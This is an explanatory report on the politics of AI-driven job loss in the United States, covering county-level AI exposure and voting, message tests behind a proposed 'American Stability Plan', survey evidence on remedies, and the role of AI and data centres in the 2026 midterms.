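For now, the places where people work most with AI mostly vote Democratic. In *The political geography of AI exposure*, a Brookings Institution study, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) found that 62 of the 100 most exposed counties voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, even though Trump won the great majority of the country's roughly 3,100 counties. Those 62 had three quarters of the 100 counties' population and included Manhattan, San Francisco and Seattle's King County.

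The researchers scored each occupation using Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude models. They gave twice as much weight to uses in which the model did the task almost alone as to those in which a person worked alongside it. They then averaged the scores for each county, weighted by how many people there worked in each occupation.

The differences between states are fairly small. Scores ranged from 13% to 17% in highly exposed states such as Massachusetts, New York and California, and from 10% to 11% in the least exposed, such as Mississippi and Wyoming. Muro and colleagues stress that they found a correlation, which comes from where office workers live. They do not claim that AI makes anyone vote Democratic or that these counties will soon lose jobs.

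Democrats could benefit from this map because their own voters would press them to act, while Republicans could dismiss the problem. But extra votes in Manhattan or San Francisco would not change who wins there. Arizona and Georgia matter more to the party's chances, since Trump won both in 2024 and they are among the 15 most exposed states. Nevada, another swing state, ranks last in exposure.

Bove (2026) points out in *AI anxiety is mostly a blue state problem* that the map is also a danger for Democrats, because they govern most of the exposed cities. If a big employer cut thousands of office jobs, a Democratic mayor could face falling tax revenue and angry residents, with little power to change national policy. Leicht sees another risk. Democrats would have to offer worried voters concrete measures, and he thinks few of the available ones work.

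The voters Shor found leaving the Democrats in 2024 were mainly immigrants and people who paid little attention to politics. Many of them do not have the office jobs most exposed to AI, so a message about protecting professional careers could sound to them like a concern of better-off people. To win them back on AI, Democrats would have to connect it to jobs and prices in general.

### When AI created jobs

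Antoniades and colleagues carried out one of the first studies of how AI in local labour markets affected actual votes. They used millions of online job advertisements from the data company Lightcast to measure AI jobs' share of the demand for workers in each county. They then compared how the vote changed between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections in counties with higher and lower shares.

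Counties that were already thriving might have attracted AI employers and become more Democratic for other reasons. To account for this, the researchers used a shift-share design, which combines a nationwide change with earlier differences between places. The change was the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and a county's mix of occupations determined how strongly the boom affected it. As a check, they looked for the same pattern between 2016 and 2020, before companies had widely adopted AI.

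A rise of one standard deviation in the AI share of local labour demand, about 0.1%, raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 percentage points. The gain was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 points in Democratic strongholds. The researchers suggest that moderate voters rewarded the Democratic president, Joe Biden, for a better local economy, and that the new jobs attracted educated workers, who tend to vote Democratic. Democrats lost ground nationally in 2024, so the "gain" usually means that they lost less than they otherwise would have.

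The effect is surprisingly large for such a small change in job advertisements. Part of it may come from a broader local boom that coincided with the AI jobs, although the researchers controlled for several other economic changes.

This evidence is about AI creating jobs, so it doesn't directly show what happens when AI destroys them. Still, if voters reward the president's party for AI jobs, they will probably punish it when those jobs disappear. In 2024 that party was the Democrats, and in 2028 it will be the Republicans. This fits Hall's view that the party in the White House will suffer, and it suggests the Democrats' advantage on AI depends largely on being in opposition.

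### AI and jobs in the 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from the Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the Democratic 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Prices and the economy seem to have been the main reasons. In exit polls by CBS News (2026), most voters said inflation had caused them hardship, and people who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats. Mehlman (2026), in *The 2026 Midterm Elections*, cites a poll in which 63% blamed Trump's policies for higher prices.

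When the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their choices, AI came last, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Similarly, in Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% named AI as the country's biggest issue, compared with 29% for the cost of living and 10% for jobs and the economy.

In one exit poll, by contrast, 56% of voters called AI data centres a "major" factor in their vote for Congress (Mathis, 2026, *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*). Both results can be right, because a voter can call several issues major but name only one as the most important. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reported that data centres were not the most important issue. Most self-identified Republicans opposed having one nearby, yet they still voted overwhelmingly for their own party. Even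 strong feelings about AI, then, did not usually outweigh party loyalty.

The parties had hardly begun to disagree about AI's effect on jobs. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from 1, an AI sceptic, to 5, an AI booster. The parties' average scores were close on jobs and the economy but far apart on data centres, at 3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats. Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. This is little evidence that they lost because of their views on AI without a comparison with Republicans who won in similar districts.

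Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic candidates in Texas, Michigan and elsewhere, said younger union members in Michigan feared for careers they were only starting, as Mills reports. Some worried about going into debt to learn skills that AI would make useless. But Mamo thought most voters' anger was more general, a feeling that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". He also said it would be hard to tell which layoffs AI had caused.

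Some of the voters Trump had gained in 2024 returned to the Democrats without any wave of AI layoffs. Quarshie (2026) reports in *Shifting demographics helped Democrats win big* that exit polls showed voters of colour moving back. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found young voters less likely to support House Republicans than they had been to support Trump. Both groups had been relatively optimistic about AI in the March survey by Blue Rose Research, so AI is unlikely to have brought them back. Their return fits Shor's belief that economic hardship can quickly undo political loyalties. But many people who pay little attention to politics skip midterms, so part of the change may reflect who turned out.

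The midterms could not test Shor's 3% claim, because AI had not yet displaced workers on that scale, but they changed what the parties can say about AI. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and voters may expect them to act on job losses as well as complain about them. Republicans have also started to shift their position. Mathis reports that on 11 November Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, endorsed a nationwide moratorium on data centres. David Plouffe, who managed Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign, has predicted that Vance will break with Trump on AI in 2027. If he does, Democrats could lose some of the advantage Shor sees for them. But Vance would find it harder than Hawley to persuade voters that he had changed his mind, because he has served in the administration that promoted AI.

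## What does Shor think politicians should promise, and would it win votes?

Shor wants politicians to offer a new social contract that gives people strong economic security as AI spreads. According to Rosa Del Mar, he predicts that without one, each trade will fight for its own protective rules and the country will lose much of what it could gain from AI.

If accountants expect AI to take their jobs and the government offers them nothing, they will lobby for a law that requires a human accountant, and translators, paralegals and drivers will do the same. Each law keeps one group in work but raises prices for everyone else, including workers protected by other laws. People who know they will keep their income and home have less reason to fight for such laws. Hobart's guild economy is therefore roughly what Shor wants to avoid.

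An experiment by Anelli and colleagues partly supports this argument. Showing workers videos of AI doing the main task of their own occupation affected their support for restrictive policies, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution, according to *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). So workers who feel threatened may think of restrictions first, as Shor fears, and politicians would have to persuade them that a safety net is better.

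Andrew Hall doubts that anyone can settle the terms of a social contract in advance. In Free Systems, he advises AI companies against proposing one before a backlash, because such offers lack credibility and "a coalition to enforce them". Politicians have the same problem, since a later Congress can repeal what this one promises. Hall wants the people affected to help negotiate the eventual bargain, but he also wants good policies ready before the backlash. He and Shor therefore disagree more about when to make the promise than about whether to prepare.

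### The American Stability Plan

The campaign-style video in the Blue Rose Research report turns this idea into an offer. Its "American Stability Plan" promises:

- a new job for anyone who loses one to AI, with their income protected up to $250,000;
- high-quality health care for their family, without premiums;
- protection from losing their home, as long as they are willing to work.

Corporations and billionaires who profit from AI would pay for it. The script leaves out how long the protection would last, who would provide the jobs and how the government would make up lost income. If the government paid the whole difference, a manager who went from $120,000 to a guaranteed job at $50,000 would receive $70,000 a year. For 4.9 million displaced workers, about 3% of those with jobs, replacing an average loss of $30,000 would cost about $147 billion a year. For 17 million workers, it would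 cost $510 billion. Neither figure includes health care, housing or the jobs themselves.

Molly Kinder, who researches AI and work, objects to replacing high salaries with government cheques. In Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, she asks why anyone would still police the streets or build houses if everyone received enough to replace a software engineer's pay. She is criticising a universal basic income, whereas the Stability Plan would cover only displaced workers. Even so, the manager in the example would have no financial reason to look for a $90,000 job, because the government would pay $40,000 less. Kinder prefers narrower measures, such as wage insurance for older workers and a white-collar apprenticeship fund paid for by companies that cut young workers.

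Both podcast summaries give the income limit as $150,000, but the Blue Rose report contains only the $250,000 script, and Bloomberg's episode description gives no limit. The summaries also describe a slightly different package, with protection from eviction but no health care. Shor may have been talking about a separate test, or he may have misremembered the figure or simplified the plan. The difference in limits would matter mainly to well-paid professionals, because most American workers earn less than $150,000.

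### What voters chose

Blue Rose asked four questions about remedies and who should pay for them in its survey of 11 March:

| Question | Answer | All | Harris voters | Swing voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government's priority | Help displaced workers, even if it limits tech profits | 58% | 67% | 56% | 50% |
| | Give tech companies incentives, even if jobs disappear | 20% | 15% | 23% | 24% |
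| Protection from job losses | Create good-paying jobs | 54% | 57% | 53% | 51% |
| | Give people money directly | 17% | 21% | 15% | 13% |
| | Do not intervene | 15% | 8% | 17% | 22% |
| Tech companies' AI profits | Limit them and make companies pay for lost jobs | 55% | 64% | 55% | 46% |
| | Allow whatever the market will bear | 24% | 18% | 24% | 30% |
| How to fund a programme | Tax the companies that profit most from AI | 49% | 47% | 48% | 50% |
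| | Tax net worth above $50 million | 27% | 33% | 26% | 20% |

(The remaining respondents were not sure.)

Trump voters favoured helping workers by two to one, and they were as keen as Harris voters on taxing AI companies. They were much less keen on a wealth tax. A Democrat seeking their support would do better to blame AI profits than wealth in general.

The preference for jobs over cash fits a job guarantee well, but it is weaker evidence about the income guarantee, because none of the four questions covered protecting a displaced worker's earnings up to a limit. Voters might see that protection as insurance for people who had worked, or as an unusually generous cheque for professionals.

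Shor also cites two-to-one support for price controls as a sign that voters have become more radical. In Blue Rose's December survey the margin was 56% to 22%, with Trump voters in favour by 44% to 31%. But the wording of the option in favour began with the claim that big corporations were raising prices "unfairly". People who agreed with that but disliked price controls had no good answer.

ITIF makes a similar objection to the question about helping workers. It argues that the wording assumes a conflict between workers and technology companies, even though technology that raises productivity has generally raised living standards. The objection is sound, because respondents could not choose both help and innovation. The two options also had unequal downsides, since helping workers would only reduce company profits, while supporting companies would eliminate jobs. The 58% figure therefore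 doesn't measure how many voters would accept higher taxes or slower growth themselves.

ITIF goes too far, though, when it concludes that the answers reveal nothing about what people want. People answering the question about jobs and cash could reject government intervention altogether, and only 15% did. In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy a much plainer question, whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. Among those who had read no political message beforehand, 64% said yes.

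Support for particular kinds of help can be even higher. At least 80% of 2,511 working-class voters polled for Working Families Power, a progressive group, wanted government support for retraining people who lose jobs to AI, according to The New Republic's *Democrats Are Missing a Huge Opportunity to Win Working-Class Voters*. Working Families Power campaigns for such policies, but ITIF also wants governments to do much more to help displaced workers find new jobs.

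### How a message test works

A popular policy may still win no votes, so Blue Rose also tests whether hearing about it changes which party people support. It shows a video to randomly chosen respondents and compares their answers with those of people who did not see it:

effect = Democratic support among viewers − Democratic support among non-viewers

Because the video is shown to people at random, the two groups should otherwise be alike. If 47% of viewers and 45% of non-viewers support the Democrat, the estimated effect is two points.

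Small effects require large samples. With n people in each group and the parties about level, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly

1.96 × √(0.5/n).

Blue Rose Research tested 21 messages on 5,474 people in *New Research on Gas Prices* (2026). If it had divided them equally into 21 audiences and a comparison group, each group would have had about 249 people, and the margin of error would have been almost nine points. A two-point margin would require about 4,800 people per group. Blue Rose can reduce the margin by showing each person several messages or by using what it already knows about them, but a single test of this size is still weak evidence of which of two good messages is better.

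Blue Rose's AI report draws on much more evidence, combining tests of more than 1,000 social-media and influencer-style videos between January 2025 and March 2026. It found that "AI-specific populism" increased support for Democrats more than any other topic. Shor said on the podcast that combining AI with populism also worked better than using either alone.

Combining so many tests reduces the influence of any one lucky result. But although viewers were randomly assigned to videos, some topics may still have had better scripts than others. Videos about AI may have been newer, more frightening or more generous in their promises than videos about gas prices, for example. The Stability Plan video also offers health care and housing, which might have won votes without any mention of AI.

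Shor said the package with the $150,000 limit tested better than 98% of clips made by Democratic professionals, and polled at +30 overall and +15 among Trump voters, according to the unsigned summary of the Bloomberg episode. These figures appear only in that summary. Rosa Del Mar confirms only that the package did extremely well, including among Trump voters.

The plus figures are probably the share who supported the package minus the share who opposed it. They cannot plausibly mean that 30% of voters switched parties. The 98% is a ranking, so it does not measure how many votes the package would move, and the best results in a large set of tests are usually partly due to luck. If 1,000 clips all worked equally well and each estimate had a standard error of two points, the top 20 would still appear at least four points better than average. It is unclear from the published material whether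 Blue Rose corrected for this.

### The claim that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs

ITIF's most serious charge is that the five-year forecast at the start of the Stability Plan video has no credible basis for its 75% figure. ITIF accuses Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation".

ITIF is right to question the 75% figure. The script gives no source for it, and losing that share of American jobs would put more than 120 million people out of work. Even Dario Amodei has warned of only 10 to 20 percent unemployment. A campaign that used the line would also give its opponents an easy rebuttal.

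The false claim also weakens the test. Viewers who believe that three quarters of jobs are about to disappear have an obvious reason to want a job guarantee, so a video with an honest forecast might do worse. Blue Rose could find out by testing the same promises with and without the 75% line. But the claim does not discredit the survey questions about remedies, since nothing in the report suggests that respondents saw the video first.

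### From a survey to an election

Battiston and colleagues tested something closer to political action by surveying 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. They randomly assigned some to read a statement by a fictitious politician and the rest to read nothing. One statement was optimistic about AI and automation, another was pessimistic and promised to protect workers, and a third gave both sides. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign a petition on Change.org.

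| Statement | Wanting intervention | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

(Changes are relative to people who read no statement.)

The researchers conclude that making AI a political issue changes opinions about policy but reduces engagement. The pessimistic statement matters most for Shor because it is closest to what he recommends. It raised demand for intervention but did not make people more or less likely to sign. About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on policy views.

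Their results also show how far intentions can be from action. Almost 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so on the website. Answering a Blue Rose survey question about voting takes as little effort as saying one would sign a petition.

The experiment did not directly test the Stability Plan. Its pessimistic statement promised policies to protect workers but no specific income or home guarantee, and the study did not measure votes. It also took place before coding agents made the threat to office work so visible. Still, Battiston and colleagues cite earlier research in which promises to protect workers won candidates less support when the threat was automation or AI than when it was offshoring. A message Democrats use about factories moving abroad may therefore not work as well for AI.

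People who take surveys are also paid to watch, while a voter at home can skip the video after three seconds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of persuasion by chatbots, notes this limit in its own experiments and warns that changing minds and getting people to act may require different techniques.

In a real campaign, opponents would also respond. CWCP, the Center for Working-Class Politics, showed people a Republican message about government waste or immigration before asking them to rate Democratic messages. Its "Kitchen Table Populism" messages beat the Republican one in nearly every case among persuadable voters. That is encouraging for Shor's general approach, but an opponent of the Stability Plan would attack its cost and its 75% claim, and CWCP didn't test either attack.

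### Which companies to blame

Blue Rose has found that the most effective messages name a villain, according to The Abundant Future's *Democrats Don’t Have to Choose Between Populism and Abundance*. The Stability Plan video blames "mega-corporations" and billionaires without naming any company. Shor's November 2025 polling suggests that leaving companies unnamed may be wise. The "Magnificent Seven", very large technology companies including Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and Amazon, had an average net favourability of +34, while "Big Tech" had −2.

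In *AIPolitics 18*, the political scientist Kyle Saunders cites these figures from a report for the Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry coalition that wants Democrats to be friendlier to the sector. The gap is plausible whatever the coalition's motives, since Google was also very popular in Blue Rose's December survey.

People can like a company's products and still want to limit its power. In July 2026, seven in ten Americans said Big Tech companies and their chief executives had too much power, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026). A trade group for smaller technology firms, which also had an interest in the result, commissioned that poll. A candidate could probably demand that Google pay more tax without losing the votes of many Google users, but would have a harder time presenting the company as an enemy.

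### Data centres

Rosa Del Mar reports that in Shor's message tests, messages about data centres moved opinion less than promises of jobs, income or protection from eviction. He also found that support for a nearby data centre rose sharply if it came with clean energy or a meaningful cut in local taxes.

Candidates in 2026 nevertheless talked a lot about data centres. Weigel (2026), in *The year tech started losing*, described a backlash that had turned politicians of both parties into AI sceptics. William Lawrence, the Democratic nominee for a competitive House seat in Michigan, influenced other candidates with his campaign against data centres.

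Democrats had a recent success to copy. In 2025 they won 60 percent of the vote against two Republicans on Georgia's Public Service Commission after attacking "sweetheart deals" for Big Tech, according to The New Republic's *Wedge Issues*. Fortune (2025) reported that electricity costs linked to data centres also helped Democrats in Virginia and New Jersey.

These victories are compatible with Shor's tests. The Georgia commission regulates electricity prices, so voters were choosing the people who would decide how much data centres added to their bills. A senator or president has less direct control over a local project. A data centre also has a specific location and a planning hearing, which makes it easier to organise against than gradual job losses, even if the issue persuades fewer people nationally.

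The wording of the promise matters too. Navigator Research found net support of +44 for building data centres while protecting consumers and making technology companies pay their share, but only +4 for slowing or stopping construction. Voters seem to care more about who pays than about blocking construction, much as Shor found when he offered them local benefits.

### Similar promises from other politicians

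Several Democrats and progressive groups made related proposals in 2026, though none of the accounts credits Shor. The Working Families Party, a progressive party that usually backs Democrats, proposed a federal programme to place people in union jobs. Mother Jones' *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026) notes that the party chose jobs over a cash dividend. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey supported the party's wider platform, which also includes a single public health insurer. The platform had few details beyond higher taxes on the wealthy, according to NOTUS's *The Working Families Party Wants Democrats to Embrace a Jobs Program*.

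Tom Steyer, a billionaire running for governor of California, promised a good job with benefits to every Californian affected by AI. In *A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era* (2026), he proposed paying for it with a "token tax", a fraction of a cent on each unit of data that large companies process with AI. Voters would have to approve the tax. Some of the revenue would create jobs in housing, wildfire prevention and the electricity grid. Unlike the Stability Plan, his proposal at least specifies what displaced workers would do.

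Alex Bores, a Democratic House candidate in New York, put more emphasis on cash. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* reports that his plan would make direct payments once AI had displaced a meaningful number of workers. A token tax, public stakes in leading AI companies and changes to the tax code would pay for it. Tying the payments to displacement would keep the cost down if the job losses never came. But Blue Rose's 54% to 17% result suggests that direct payments would be harder to sell to voters than Steyer's jobs, even though Bores would also spend some of the money on training.

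Super PACs, political groups that can raise unlimited money, also spent heavily against Bores, with funding from AI billionaires. No message test had included this kind of spending. In September, Common Dreams' *'F*ck the Consultants'* (2026) included a complaint that other candidates were avoiding AI for fear of the same attacks. After the midterms, a Democratic group began working on an AI agenda for the 2028 presidential election, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026).
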